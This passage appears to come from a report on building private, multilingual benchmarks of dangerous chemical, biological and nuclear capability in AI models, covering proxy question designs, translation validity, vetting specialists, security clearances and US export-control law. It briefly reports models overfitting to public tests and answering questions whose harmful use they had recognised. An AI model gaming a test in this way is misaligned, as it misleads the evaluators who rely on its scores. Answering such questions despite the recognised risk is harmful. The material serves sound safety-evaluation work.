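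DualChem also tests whether a model identifies the risk. Models often identified a question's possible harmful use but answered it anyway, and their ratings of the risk's severity agreed only weakly with experts' ratings. Sehwag said in an interview for FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* that she would have expected models to refuse more when the risk was high and the benefit low, but the results showed no such pattern.

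Sehwag gave FedScoop the example of a question about how to synthesise a protein, since the same process could produce something good or something bad. Thousands of students could ask such a question, so it is fairly safe to write down, but a model may answer it well simply because it is good at chemistry. Scale's figures show that models can help with dual-use chemistry. They don't show how much that help would matter to an attacker, and measuring that would again require some explicitly dangerous questions for comparison.

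Scale still keeps the questions private. Its head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning they do well on the test without having the wider ability. Even a set of harmless proxies therefore needs some protection. Fenkell also said that Scale could easily build similar tests in other domains, but Scale sells this kind of work, and his claim does not cover other languages.

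### Harmless stand-ins and whole tasks

Evaluators can also ask about a dangerous procedure but replace the dangerous organism or material with a harmless one. Our bakery could ask about making an ordinary supermarket rye by the same method. This reveals less than a question about the secret loaf would, and it tests the whole method instead of scattered facts about it.

In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III*, Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025) object that a model's ability with a stand-in may not match its ability with the pathogen it replaces. Models learn from public material, which for notorious pathogens includes less about laboratory handling and more about their history as weapons. A model may therefore know less or more about the notorious pathogen than about the stand-in, and nobody can tell in advance which.

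Their own benchmark, a set of 1,010 open-ended prompts, names real bacteria but has no answer key. The team argues that leaving out the answers reduces the information hazard enough to allow real names. Two of the benchmark's three formats replace the name of the bacterium with a placeholder, which the evaluator fills in before the test. A commissioner could do the same for almost any kind of question, since a stolen template reveals less than a completed one.

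Without an answer key, people have to mark the answers. In the pilot, 15 experts each rated between 200 and 400 answers for accuracy, completeness, novelty, safety and how likely a user would be to accept them. There were 942 answers, so each received roughly three to six ratings per answer on average. This is expensive, and it moves some of the hazard into the results. Once an expert has marked an answer as accurate and complete, the marked file contains what the answer key would have contained, so the commissioner has to protect the results more carefully than the questions.

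*Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2025), the first paper in the series, sets out the benchmark's structure. It divides the broad activities that make up a biological attack into elements, then tasks, then the questions an attacker might have, and finally the exact prompts for the model. The scheme covers only bacteria so far.

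They developed it because they see three problems with broad sets of questions such as WMDP:

- An average can hide a complete capability. A model might fail 75% of the questions, but if the 25% it gets right together explain how to do one dangerous task, it is more dangerous than its score suggests. The opposite distortion is possible too, because ten or twenty questions may depend on a single underlying skill, so one small improvement can look like a large one.
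- Attackers differ in ability. A small group with little training would ask more basic questions than a state laboratory would. Such groups are also more likely to attempt an attack, and have more to gain from a model's help.
- Much of an attack is not biology. It also involves choosing a target and avoiding detection, and benchmarks written by biologists tend to leave these out.

The first criticism is strong, and it applies to any test that reports only an average. But a question set that is arranged by task and covers every stage also comes closest to being a recipe. Evaluators could reduce that danger by storing the task structure separately from the prompts and combining them only when they analyse the results.

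Ackerman and colleagues also admit that, as far as they know, nobody who develops these benchmarks has ever planned or carried out a biological attack. The experts reason from past cases, so even their most explicit questions are guesses at what an attacker would need. This limitation applies to every design here.

The five designs compare as follows. The column on leaks assumes that a thief gets the questions and any answer key.

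| Design | What a leak reveals | What it measures | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precursors, neighbours and components | Expert knowledge short of full instructions, and hints about which topics matter | Written knowledge close to the dangerous kind | High scores are ambiguous, and the only validity check was small |
| Practical troubleshooting | Tacit know-how that is hard to find elsewhere | Ability to solve laboratory problems on paper | Misses physical skill and access to equipment |
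| Ambiguous dual-use questions | Useful chemistry with legitimate purposes | Accuracy, and whether the model responds to risk | May mostly reflect general skill in chemistry |
| Harmless stand-ins | A general method, but little about the real organism or material | Ability to carry out the method with the stand-in | Public material on the real thing may be quite different |
| Task-based prompts without a key | The stages of an attack, and the answers too if the thief also gets the marked results | Help with whole tasks, including the non-technical parts | Needs expert markers for every run, and covers only bacteria |

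### Whether a proxy survives translation

A proxy depends on the link between scores on the proxy questions and scores on the hazardous questions they replace, and that link may differ in another language. Psychologists who adapt questionnaires for other countries call this a problem of measurement invariance. A test has measurement invariance if the same score means the same thing in every group that takes it. Neither the WMDP paper nor the DualChem announcement reports such a check.

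Technical standards are one reason the link can change. German and French millers both grade flour by the ash it leaves when burned, but German type 550 is roughly French T55. A French question that mentions type 550 would puzzle a competent French baker. It might also lead a model trained on French baking books to answer wrongly, which would lower its score even though its knowledge of bread was good.

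Names cause similar trouble. In the pilot by Ackerman and colleagues, the model sometimes mistook the bacterium brucella for Brussels sprouts and answered about the vegetable instead. This happened in English, the language in which models perform best. Transliterating a name into another script would create more opportunities for such errors, and an evaluator who could not read the answers might count the errors as ignorance or caution.

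Textbooks determine what counts as basic knowledge. A German apprentice baker learns early why rye dough has to be sour. In a country where hardly anyone bakes with rye, the same fact may appear only in specialist literature. A precursor question about it would then be much harder, and a model could get it wrong because it had seen little text on the subject in that language, even if it had learned the more advanced facts from English. The question might also belong in a different hazard level, so the original reviewers' decision that it was safe would no longer hold.

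The problem with stand-ins could be worse in some languages than in others. One language may have a large historical literature on a dangerous organism and almost no laboratory manuals on the harmless substitute, while the reverse may be true in another. A stand-in that makes a model look slightly too capable in English could therefore make it look much too weak in another language. Ackerman and colleagues do not discuss languages, but this possibility follows directly from their argument.

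Ambiguous questions may be the most likely to fail in translation, because whether a question looks innocent depends on who normally asks it. A question about keeping a rye starter alive for a month is unremarkable in a country where many people bake at home, but it could look like industrial espionage where only factories make rye bread. Even an accurate translation can lose the ambiguity that the question was meant to test. Experts would have to rate the risk again for each country, and they might disagree with the American ratings for good reasons.

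Troubleshooting questions probably work best across languages, because laboratories around the world use much of the same equipment and English terminology. But this is a guess, and such questions are unlikely to test knowledge found only in one language.

Ignoring this could produce a large error. Suppose a model answers 80% of the proxy questions and 70% of the dangerous ones correctly in English, but only 60% of the proxy questions in Turkish. An evaluator who assumes the same 10-point gap will estimate its Turkish score on the dangerous questions at 50%. But if the proxy score fell because of flour grades and clumsy translation, while the dangerous material uses international terms that the model handles well, the true figure might still be 70%, and the evaluator would wrongly report that the model was safer in Turkish.

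The only direct way to find out is to measure the link again, which means writing some dangerous questions in Turkish. With 122 private questions in English and 50 different ones in Turkish, the gap would have to change by about 15 points to stand out from chance, even if the proxy scores had no error. Translating the same private questions would give a more precise comparison, because differences in difficulty would partly cancel out, but it would miss whatever is known only in Turkish.

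A cheaper but partial check is to test the method on a harmless subject, such as baking. Evaluators could prepare basic and advanced questions in both languages and see whether basic scores predict advanced scores equally well in each. If they don't, there is little reason to trust a translated proxy in virology. If they do, that is encouraging, but the result may not carry over to dangerous subjects because their literature has gaps that the literature on harmless subjects doesn't.

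A government laboratory could keep a small private set of questions on the dangerous subjects in each language and report only how well a proxy predicts scores on that set. Outsiders would learn whether the proxy works without seeing the questions. For a Turkish set, the laboratory would still need someone who knows the subject, reads its literature in Turkish and can be trusted with the questions.

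## Recruiting and vetting native-speaking specialists

Writers for a Turkish question set must know the subject, work comfortably in Turkish, want the job, have an employer who allows it, and pass the commissioner's checks. The Frontier Model Forum calls for investment in people who combine subject knowledge with language skills, but that takes years, so a commissioner has to recruit from the current pool.

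### How the pool shrinks

There seems to be no public count of native-speaking specialists, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a commissioner can contact 5,000 virologists worldwide and wants questions in a language with fairly few speakers.

| Requirement | Share who meet it (invented) | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Native-level fluency in the language | 4% | 200 |
| Hands-on experience of the particular topic | 15% | 30 |
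| Willingness to do the work | 30% | 9 |
| Permission from an employer | 60% | about 5 |
| A pass on the commissioner's checks | 75% | about 4 |

The fluency requirement excludes the most candidates here, 96 in every 100. A commissioner who recruits in a country where everyone speaks the language starts with the 200 instead, and the requirement for narrow expertise then excludes the most. If the final check is a security clearance that only one candidate in ten can get, the expected number of candidates left falls from four to about 0.5.

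Four people are too few to fill the five separate roles in the WMDP team's procedure for a biology question. The real number is probably lower, because the table treats the requirements as independent, but people with the most relevant laboratory experience often work for governments or in high-security laboratories, which tend to restrict outside work.

The shares of people who meet each requirement multiply, so doubling any one share doubles the number of people left. A commissioner can't double the number of Turkish-speaking virologists within a few months, but better terms or a polite letter to a head of department might double the share who agree to take part. The commissioner should probably focus on getting more people to agree, even though the fluency requirement rules out far more people than refusals do.

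*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports how many people dropped out during recruitment for a study by Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights. In the study, people with little scientific training planned simulated attacks, some with a model's help and some without. The recruiters invited over 7,000 people, of whom more than 2,000 registered and 527 ended up in the study, fewer than 8% of those invited. Three of the four domains required only one relevant college course, and the nuclear domain had no minimum requirement, although all four excluded people who knew too much. Specialists may respond to an invitation quite differently from students, but if the 30 topic specialists in the table dropped out at the same rate, only about two would remain.

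### How two projects chose their experts

SecureBio did not require much research experience from contributors to a project on practical laboratory problems. Its information sheet asks for at least one year of graduate-level laboratory research, so a doctoral student in virology could qualify. But the questions had to be hard enough that a trained biologist from another field would not be able to find the answer even with a fairly serious search of the literature. SecureBio invited contributors to take on more tasks only if their first set was good enough.

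Judging candidates by the questions they write instead of their titles suits smaller languages. A commissioner who insists on professors may find only three, all busy, while a dozen of their students do the laboratory work every day. Considering those students enlarges the pool without lowering the standard of the test, provided that somebody is qualified to judge the questions.

SecureBio also recruited by referral and paid a small bonus for productive recruits. Referral is quick, and the referrer can comment on the candidate's character. But SecureBio is a non-profit in Boston, and its contacts probably know mostly people who work in English, so a commissioner who needs Thai-speaking specialists would have to start from a different network.

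Gupta and colleagues used stricter criteria for the experts who marked the simulated plans. They list 46 technical experts: 12 each for chemical and biological weapons, and 11 each for radiological and nuclear. A technical expert could qualify in any of three ways:

- a doctorate in the relevant field, finished or at an advanced stage
- specific expertise in CBRN weapons
- for the radiological and nuclear domains, decades in technical roles at nuclear reactors

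The 32 operational experts judged matters such as whether the police would stop a plot. Each needed a finished or nearly finished doctorate on the tactics of terrorists or criminals, substantial peer-reviewed work on the subject, or significant experience (typically ten years or more) in military, intelligence or police roles.

The two groups add up to 78 experts, but the paper's conclusion gives the total as 67. The radiological and nuclear panels consisted largely of the same people, even though the study was in English and backed by Amazon. This overlap would account for most or all of the difference.

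None of these criteria includes a second language. Each plan needed marks from at least two technical experts, and the chemical part of the study produced about 180 plans, so its 12 chemists gave roughly 30 marks each. A Korean version of the same size would need 12 chemists who could do that work in Korean, or fewer chemists each marking more plans. Accepting reactor experience as a qualification would help, since a retired engineer may know things that never appeared in a journal. Accepting military or intelligence experience would be awkward, because candidates from outside the commissioner's own country would have worked for a foreign government's security services.

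### What each check catches and misses

SecureBio's information sheet mentions one document to sign, covering privacy, pay and similar terms. It doesn't describe any background checks, though a sheet for contributors wouldn't have to. Gupta and colleagues describe manually vetting their non-expert participants to confirm that they were eligible and assign them to a domain.

A sensible order puts the cheap checks first and tells candidates little until they have passed most of them. In practice that would mean eight steps:

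1. Identity: a passport and a video call catch an impostor, but not a real person with bad intentions. Names from other scripts cause trouble, because the same person may spell a name one way on a passport and another way in a journal.
2. Credentials: a university can confirm a degree, which exposes an invented one. It can't confirm that the holder still remembers how to do the work, and some universities will not answer a stranger abroad.
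3. Publications: a list of papers shows what someone has worked on and in which language. But the ninth of twenty authors may never have touched the experiment, and people in industry or government laboratories may have published nothing.
4. References: a former supervisor may know that a candidate is careless with confidential data. But candidates choose their own referees, and in a small field the referee may be a close friend or a rival. Asking also tells the referee that somebody is commissioning questions in that language.
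5. Conflicts of interest: a declaration catches the candidate who openly works for the developer of the model, or for a company that sells a competing test. It relies on honesty, so the commissioner should compare it with the candidate's public record.
6. Sanctions lists: these name people and organisations with whom a government restricts dealings. A search can reveal that the candidate's employer is on a list even if the candidate isn't. It misses anyone whom no government has listed, and common names produce false matches.
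7. Interview: a specialist who speaks the language can tell within half an hour whether a candidate really knows the subject and can discuss it in that language. A good liar can still hide a motive. The interviewer also has to come from the same tiny pool as the candidates.
8. Trial items: a few questions on a harmless topic reveal who can write a clear question and a fair marking guide. They reveal nothing about loyalty, and a candidate may have had help. SecureBio forbids contributors to draft questions with language models, but enforcing that on someone working at home is difficult.

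Specialists may need their employer's permission to contribute. SecureBio tells contributors to check whether their contracts allow paid outside work, and notes that restrictions often exempt small amounts of time or money. If a contributor cannot be paid, it offers to discuss some other acknowledgement. A commissioner abroad may have to explain the project to an employer who has never heard of dangerous-capability evaluations, giving enough detail to get permission without revealing what the questions cover.

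Suspicion can also lead a project to reject honest people. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one candidate in 1,000 has bad intentions, and that an interview raises doubts about half of such people and 5% of honest ones. Among 1,000 candidates, the interviewer would on average doubt about 50 honest people and 0.5 dishonest ones, so about 99% of the doubts would be mistaken. An employer with hundreds of applicants can turn away everyone who seems slightly odd and still fill the role, but a commissioner with four candidates should investigate a vague doubt before rejecting anyone.

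None of the eight steps would reliably stop a qualified specialist who takes the job to learn what evaluators fear. Their degree would be real, their referees sincere and their trial questions excellent. They could learn enough from the brief without stealing the finished test.

The commissioner can limit what each writer learns by assigning writers different parts of the subject without telling them which hazard it is concerned about. The questions will be a little less pointed because the writers have to guess their purpose. In a language with only four available specialists, though, each writer has to cover more of the subject and so sees more of the plan. Dividing the work this way is therefore least effective in the smallest fields, where a malicious insider is also hardest to detect because nobody else in the field can judge the person's conduct.

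Having few specialists in a language also weakens anonymity. SecureBio hides writers' names from reviewers and other writers, and lets contributors stay out of the published acknowledgements. But if only four people could have written a question in a given language, a reviewer from the same field can probably guess which of them did.

### When the law requires a clearance

A security clearance is a government's formal decision that a person may see classified information. It is legally necessary when the work involves such information or a government contract requires it. A private company that pays a virologist to write questions from published papers and general laboratory experience usually needs no clearances, however dangerous the questions might be. Nuclear subjects need more care because US secrecy law is broader for them.

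The Forum says that private test sets in several languages require more "cleared personnel", without specifying whether it means people with government clearances or people the commissioner has checked. The difference matters for recruitment because a company can finish its own checks in a few weeks and accept candidates of any nationality, subject to sanctions and export rules. A government clearance takes longer, needs a sponsoring organisation and excludes most of the world's population.

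In the United States, Executive Order 12968 generally limits clearances to citizens. An agency can give a non-citizen with special expertise limited access for a particular project, but only to material the government would be willing to release to that person's country of citizenship. Investigators must also be able to examine the previous ten years of the person's life. British clearances depend more on residence. Applicants normally need about five years in the UK for Security Check, the level for regular access to secret material, and ten for Developed Vetting, the level for top-secret work, though some posts are open only to British nationals. A Turkish virologist who has lived in London for a decade might therefore qualify for a British clearance, while one with permanent residence in Boston would need American citizenship first.

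Citizenship only makes an American candidate eligible for consideration. Officials then apply the Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), which apply to consultants and outside experts as well as government staff. The thirteen guidelines cover matters such as debt, drug use, criminal conduct and foreign influence. Officials weigh favourable and unfavourable information about the person's whole life, and must resolve any doubt in favour of national security. The Department of Energy has adopted the same standards for access to classified matter and to special nuclear material, which includes plutonium and enriched uranium, so they also affect many nuclear specialists.

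A security clearance gives some assurance that a specialist is trustworthy, but it doesn't show whether they can write a test question. A commissioner that requires clearances for unclassified work gets more thorough background checks than it could do itself, but it rules out most of its candidates.

### Why ties abroad slow or block a clearance

The guideline on foreign influence is the main obstacle for native speakers. Under it, officials assess whether a candidate's contact with relatives, friends or professional associates who are citizens or residents of another country creates a heightened risk of pressure or exploitation. They also consider property and business interests abroad, and whether the candidate lives with someone whose own ties create such a risk. A candidate who has done nothing wrong can still raise concern, because a foreign government could threaten a relative, or offer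 to help one, in return for secrets.

The knowledge that makes a specialist useful often comes with ties to countries where the language is spoken. Someone who learned chemistry in Russian probably studied in a Russian-speaking country, has former classmates there, and keeps up with the local literature partly through colleagues who write it.

Such ties can weigh heavily against an applicant. In April 2026, for example, a judge at the US defence department's hearings office denied a clearance to a 43-year-old engineer who had earned both his degrees in Russia and worked there for a company that built power plants (Harvey, 2026, *ISCR Case No. 25-00963*). He had moved to the United States in 2016 and become a citizen in 2022, and he owned a home there and was raising four children. His manager and others vouched for him. But his mother, his wife's parents and six siblings lived in Russia.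 He had given his mother about $5,000 over the years, and his wife owned a share of a flat worth roughly $52,000.

Harvey stressed that the decision was not a judgement on the engineer's loyalty. Close ties abroad do not automatically disqualify an applicant, but a single relative can be enough to raise the concern, and applicants with family in a hostile country carry a "very heavy burden" of persuasion. The engineer had reduced contact with his relatives to ease the government's worries, but this could have only a limited effect because earlier rulings give more weight to the nature of a tie than to the number of phone calls. He applied in May 2024, and the process took 23 months even with a request near the end to speed it up, which is longer than many evaluation projects last.

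Specialists who grew up in America can still be denied a clearance because of family ties abroad. In *ISCR Case No. 17-04126*, Matchinski denied one to someone with lifelong ties to the United States who had married a Russian citizen with close family in Russia.

By contrast, Leonard (2003), in *ISCR Case No. 02-08127*, granted a clearance to an applicant with family in Vietnam. The record of another case at the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals quotes an Energy Department opinion that foreign relatives alone don't raise a concern unless the government explains how they increase the risk. These few rulings can't show how often native speakers get clearances, but they suggest that the country matters at least as much as the closeness of the family relationship. A Danish speaker with parents in Copenhagen should therefore have a much easier time than the engineer did.

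This complicates the choice of languages, because the Forum recommends prioritizing them partly by where dangerous actors are present. Where those actors include a hostile state or operate from one, the specialists who know the language best are likely to have the ties that officials find hardest to accept. A commissioner that requires clearances may therefore have its best coverage in the languages of friendly countries.

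### Citizenship and national origin in hiring

Advertising only for American citizens to avoid this difficulty can be illegal in the United States. The U.S. Department of Justice's *How to Avoid Immigration-Related Discrimination when Complying with U.S. Export Control Laws* (2024), a fact sheet for employers, explains that the Immigration and Nationality Act generally forbids hiring decisions based on citizenship, immigration status or national origin. An employer may limit a job by citizenship or immigration status if a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it. An employer would normally meet that condition if the job really requires a clearance, but not if the employer just feels that the work is sensitive.

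Employers have often cited export rules to justify hiring only citizens. Those rules restrict sharing certain technology with foreigners, even inside the United States, but they contain no hiring requirements. They also let "US persons" at American companies use controlled material without a licence, and that group includes permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum as well as citizens. A Syrian chemist with asylum in Michigan is therefore treated like a citizen under these rules, and an advertisement that cites them to exclude her would go against the guidance.

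According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the department published the first version of the fact sheet on 18 April 2023, the day it announced action against General Motors. The company had merged its check for permission to work in the United States with its check for compliance with export rules. The National Law Review reports that this led the company to demand specific and unnecessary documents from newly hired non-citizens. The settlement required the company to separate the checks and stop making permanent residents show foreign passports as a condition of employment.

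*Anti-Discrimination Concerns in Light of U.S. Export Control Compliance Requirements*, published on JD Supra, concludes from recent cases that the department objects to simple policies of hiring only US persons. According to another JD Supra commentary, the department expects employers to allow reasonable time to get an export licence for a good candidate who needs one. This wait is a real burden on a short project, so a commissioner should include it in the schedule before advertising.

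The U.S. Department of Justice recommends checking candidates' export status only for jobs that involve controlled material, telling candidates why the employer is asking, and storing the export-control documents separately from the forms that prove permission to work. A commissioner could also divide the work, so that people without authorisation write the unrestricted questions while the lawyers handle the restricted ones.

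"Native speaker" is also an imprecise description of the person an evaluator wants, who must be able to read a technical paper in Korean and write a natural question about it. An American who did a doctorate in Seoul may be able to do that, and a Korean who moved to Chicago at the age of six may not. Advertising for professional written Korean and giving applicants a short test is a better way to find this skill than advertising for Koreans, which selects people by origin.

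The fact sheet covers only one American statute, and other federal, state and local laws may apply. Many question writers are freelancers, and the Act may protect them only if the law treats them as employees. Still, the rule for employees is a reasonable minimum for freelancers, and a project that needs the goodwill of a small community of émigré scientists also has practical reasons to follow it.

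### Splitting the expertise, or moving the work

An alternative to finding both skills in one person is to pair a specialist who has a clearance with a linguist, who translates the questions into the target language and explains the model's answers. Linguists are much easier to find than bilingual virologists. But the linguist sees the questions and so also needs vetting, and the Forum warns that unvetted translators and translation services are a source of leaks.

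Like translated questions, those written by a specialist and a linguist together will miss knowledge that exists only in Turkish, because the specialist can't read the literature and the linguist can't tell which parts of it matter. For example, a rye baker from Hamburg and a Turkish interpreter could put what the baker already knows into good Turkish, but still miss a useful technique in an old manual from Trabzon. Having the baker ask questions while the interpreter reads Turkish sources would help a little, but it is slow.

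The commissioner can also recruit heritage speakers, who grew up with a language at home but went to school in another. They are often citizens already and may have fewer ties abroad. Many of them learned their science in English, though, so their everyday Turkish, for example, is better than their technical Turkish. The commissioner can test this by asking them to summarise a harmless technical paper in their home language. Some will need only a few weeks to learn the terminology. They may be more useful as reviewers than as writers, since judging whether a technical sentence is right is easier than writing one.

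The third option is to give the work to an institution in a country where people speak the language. The personal ties that block a clearance in Washington are domestic ties there, so a Swiss official would not treat a Swiss chemist's parents in Bern as a foreign influence. The Forum sees national AI safety and security institutes as natural partners because they can bring native-speaking experts together and provide secure facilities.

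Switzerland came close to this with Apertus 1.5, the open model that its Spiez Laboratory could examine before release. The laboratory, part of the Federal Office for Civil Protection, works on arms control for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and runs six accredited testing centres, so it already had relevant specialists. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) write in the *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* that the developers gave outside evaluators versions of the model with the refusals removed. A private contractor, Orange Cyberdefense Switzerland, handled the cyber tests.

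The developers kept the detailed criteria for their five-language tests private because they could help an attacker. Xu and colleagues report that none of the weapon recipes they examined contained enough information to make a weapon at home, and that the model refused less often in Serbian. They assumed a moderately skilled attacker working at home. They left out producing biological and nuclear weapons as unrealistic for such a person with a medium-sized model, so the tests did not need a Serbian-speaking virologist.

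The technical report summarises Orange Cyberdefense's findings but gives none from Spiez, and it doesn't specify which languages the laboratory used. So the Swiss example shows that a developer and a government laboratory can arrange access before a release, but it is not yet evidence that a national laboratory can produce a good hazardous test in its own language.

This route also depends on trust between institutions. A foreign developer has to let another government's laboratory examine an unreleased model, and may have to accept a score without seeing the questions behind it. The laboratory may learn about weaknesses that its own government would like to keep secret. Allies can probably settle these issues by agreement. If the language is that of a hostile state and no friendly country shares it, there may be no laboratory to ask. The commissioner then has to go back to recruiting émigrés,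 and vetting has to take account of the relatives they left behind.

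## Export-control and secrecy law on who may write and read a question

A specialist who passes every background check may still need a government licence to read the questions. Export-control law covers some technical information as well as goods, and it restricts sharing that information through emails, documents and conversations. The Frontier Model Forum warns that test prompts may fall under American export rules or foreign equivalents, which would limit who can handle and review them in each country, but it doesn't estimate how often this happens.

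The danger of a question does not decide the matter by itself. Lawyers ask what information the question contains and who will receive it.

### What makes a question controlled

Four bodies of American law matter most to a CBRN commission. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which the State Department administers, cover military items on the US Munitions List, including chemical and biological warfare agents. They also cover "technical data", which includes information required to design, produce, operate, test or repair a listed item, according to *§ 120.33 Technical data* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. The definition excludes scientific principles commonly taught in schools and universities, and general descriptions of what a weapon does. A question on why acids react with bases is therefore not technical data, even in a test about chemical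 weapons.

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover most other goods and know-how, especially those with both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them. "Technology" here means, roughly, information necessary to develop, produce or use an item. The Commerce Control List identifies the technology that needs a licence for some destinations, including technology for producing certain pathogens. BIS's *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the rules, distinguishes being "subject to the EAR" from needing a licence. Technology that is subject to the rules but not on the list can go to most people in most countries without a licence.

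The Energy Department's rules on nuclear assistance, 10 CFR Part 810, cover unclassified technology and technical help for foreign nuclear activities such as enriching uranium or running reactors. Talking a foreign engineer through a problem can count as assistance even if nobody shares a document.

The Atomic Energy Act creates a category of secret information called Restricted Data. It covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material, and the use of that material to produce energy, except data the government has declassified. Such data is secret without an official having to classify it, so lawyers call it "born secret".

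None of these definitions depends on language. If an answer key contains controlled technology in English, its Turkish translation does too and needs the same licence. The translator who reads the key is also an additional recipient, and an online translation service may send the key to a server abroad.

### Readers who count as foreign

Releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export", which the law treats as an export to that person's country. Letting the person read a document or hear its contents counts as a release. BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* explain that the rule applies to students, researchers, businesspeople and tourists, but not to "US persons", who include green-card holders and refugees.

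The two main sets of rules, the EAR and the ITAR, define a person's nationality differently. Boston College's *Key Definitions* explains that the EAR count only the most recent citizenship or permanent residence, while the ITAR count every country where the person has held citizenship or has permanent residence. If a chemist was born in Iran, later became a Turkish citizen and now works in Boston on a temporary visa, showing him controlled technology is an export to Turkey under the EAR, but to both Turkey and Iran under the ITAR. The State Department normally refuses licences for Iran, so an Iranian citizenship he no longer uses could end his part in the project.

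| Body of law | Information it covers | Whose access it restricts | Whether publication lifts the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITAR | What is required to make or operate listed military items | Foreign persons, judged by every citizenship they have held | Yes, by certain routes |
| EAR | What is necessary to develop, make or use other items | Foreign persons, judged by their latest citizenship or permanent residence | Yes, apart from some encryption software and files for making guns |
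| Part 810 | Unclassified nuclear technology and assistance | Foreign persons and foreign nuclear projects | Yes |
| Restricted Data | Nuclear weapons, special nuclear material and its use for energy | Anyone without the right clearance and a need to know | No, not until the government declassifies it |

### Public facts in a private question

Most commissioners would like to rely on the exclusion for published information. Under the EAR, unclassified technology counts as published once the public can obtain it without restrictions on passing it on, for example from an open library, a website or a journal that anyone may subscribe to. An obscure Turkish article that meets this test counts as published, just as one in *Nature* does, even though few people can read it and a leaked question based on it could tell most attackers something new.

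The ITAR have a similar exclusion for information in the "public domain", but it is narrower for foreign sources. According to the text of Part 120 hosted by the legal database Lexaris, a talk at an open conference counts only if the conference was in the United States. A technique described at an open meeting in Izmir could therefore count as "published" under the EAR but remain outside the public domain under the ITAR, at least until the proceedings were available in a public library.

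Both sets of rules also exclude fundamental research, whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, and on which they have accepted no proprietary or national-security restrictions. The University of South Florida's *Resources for SRAs* notes that the ITAR limit this exclusion to accredited American universities, while the EAR do not. A non-profit that writes questions is not a university, so it could use the exclusion only under the EAR, and only if it meant to publish. BIS says that research results otherwise within the rules become subject to the EAR once their owner decides to restrict them, and keeping a test set private is such a decision.

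A private question may contain only facts that are already public. One argument for treating it as published is that the rules control information, and copying published information into a locked file doesn't make it unpublished. This argument seems sound if the question and its key only repeat what three open papers state.

The case for treating a test question as published information gets weaker as the writer contributes more. An answer key might record which of two contradictory papers is right, or why a published method fails in practice, and that judgement may not be in print anywhere. Quist thought that this kind of expert selection creates new information, though he was writing about classification. BIS's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), a set of answers to common questions, discusses a doctoral thesis that its author wants to send to a colleague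 overseas. The thesis is not published if it is not readily available in the university library, and a private test question resembles such a thesis. Stony Brook University's *Publicly Available Information* similarly warns that information under access restrictions may not qualify as public domain.

The definitions of "published" and "public domain" do not mention test questions or compilations of public facts, so it is unclear whether they cover them. The uncertainty is greatest for questions that test tacit knowledge, but even then the answer needs a licence only if it concerns something on a control list.

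Under the ITAR, there is also a dispute about whether information is public if nobody in government approved its release. In 2015 the State Department's *International Traffic in Arms* (2015) proposed new definitions, including one for public domain. Export Law Blog's *That Was Then; This is Now* (2015) called the proposal a Catch-22, since material on the internet would be free to export unless someone had posted it without prior approval from one of several agencies. The State Department's 2016 *International Traffic in Arms* rule left the unfinished definitions to later rulemakings. The current text still lists unlimited release "in any form" as a route into the public domain only if a government department has approved it first, and does not list websites as a separate route.

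Chi Mak, an engineer accused of trying to send naval technology to China, had presented two of the papers in his case at public seminars of the American Society of Naval Engineers. According to Export Law Blog, prosecutors asked the court to stop him from telling the jury this, arguing that the State Department had certified the papers as technical data and that no court could review the certification. A jury convicted him in 2007, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in 2012. A commissioner who relies on a conference paper should keep proof of where and how it became public.

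### One commission, transfer by transfer

Suppose the United States controls the method for making a rye loaf that keeps for a year. A non-profit in Boston would face a separate legal issue when it orders questions in Turkish about the method from an Iranian-born chemist, when it sends them to a Turkish baker in Ankara for review, and when it stores them on a server in Ireland.

1. The non-profit briefs the chemist. Does the brief reveal controlled technology? A list of general topics would not, but a note explaining how bakers solve the hardest step could be a deemed export.
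2. The chemist writes a question from his own knowledge and gives it to an American colleague in Boston. Is the recipient a foreign person? She is not, so neither set of rules treats this as an export.
3. The colleague corrects his answer key and sends it back. Has she added controlled technology that he did not already have? If so, the correction may need a licence although the draft did not.
4. The non-profit emails the question to Ankara. This is an ordinary export. Does the technology need a licence for Turkey, and does the government restrict dealings with the reviewer or her employer?
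5. The reviewer shows it to a Georgian colleague. Under the EAR, this is a "deemed reexport" to Georgia. Does an exemption cover it?
6. The non-profit uploads the file to Ireland. Does the encryption meet the conditions for an exemption?
7. A laboratory in California runs the test, and its foreign employees read the questions and the model's answers. Does either contain controlled technology? A model could supply controlled details in answer to a harmless question, so the lawyers have to consider both.

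Because the direction of each transfer matters, a foreign writer may legally send the commissioner a draft that the commissioner may not return with improvements. This makes an ordinary exchange of comments awkward.

The exemptions for the fifth step suit large employers better than freelancers. BIS allows some releases to a foreign organisation's "permanent and regular" employees if the organisation is authorised to have the technology. A contractor meets that definition only by working full time and exclusively for the organisation, under its direction and long term, so a virologist who reviews questions part-time does not qualify. Some of these exemptions also require screening for "substantive contacts" with countries under American arms embargoes, such as regular travel or business relationships there. Continuing ties can rule a person out, but nationality alone does not, as with a security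 clearance.

American export rules can also apply to another country's test set if it contains controlled American technology. If an institute in Ankara includes such technology in its answer keys and sends them to a third country, the keys stay subject to the EAR when the American part exceeds 25% of their value for most destinations, or 10% for a few embargoed ones. The institute has to file a report with BIS before relying on either threshold. Because one paragraph of an answer key would be hard to price, an institute might reasonably prefer to write its own.

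### When encryption helps

Storing a file abroad is normally an export, but both the EAR and the ITAR exempt encrypted files. The conditions in BIS's rules and in eCFR's *§ 120.54 Activities that are not exports, reexports, retransfers, or temporary imports* are nearly the same:

- The information is unclassified.
- The encryption is end to end. The file stays unreadable all the way from the sender to the intended recipient, and no third party gets the means to decrypt it.
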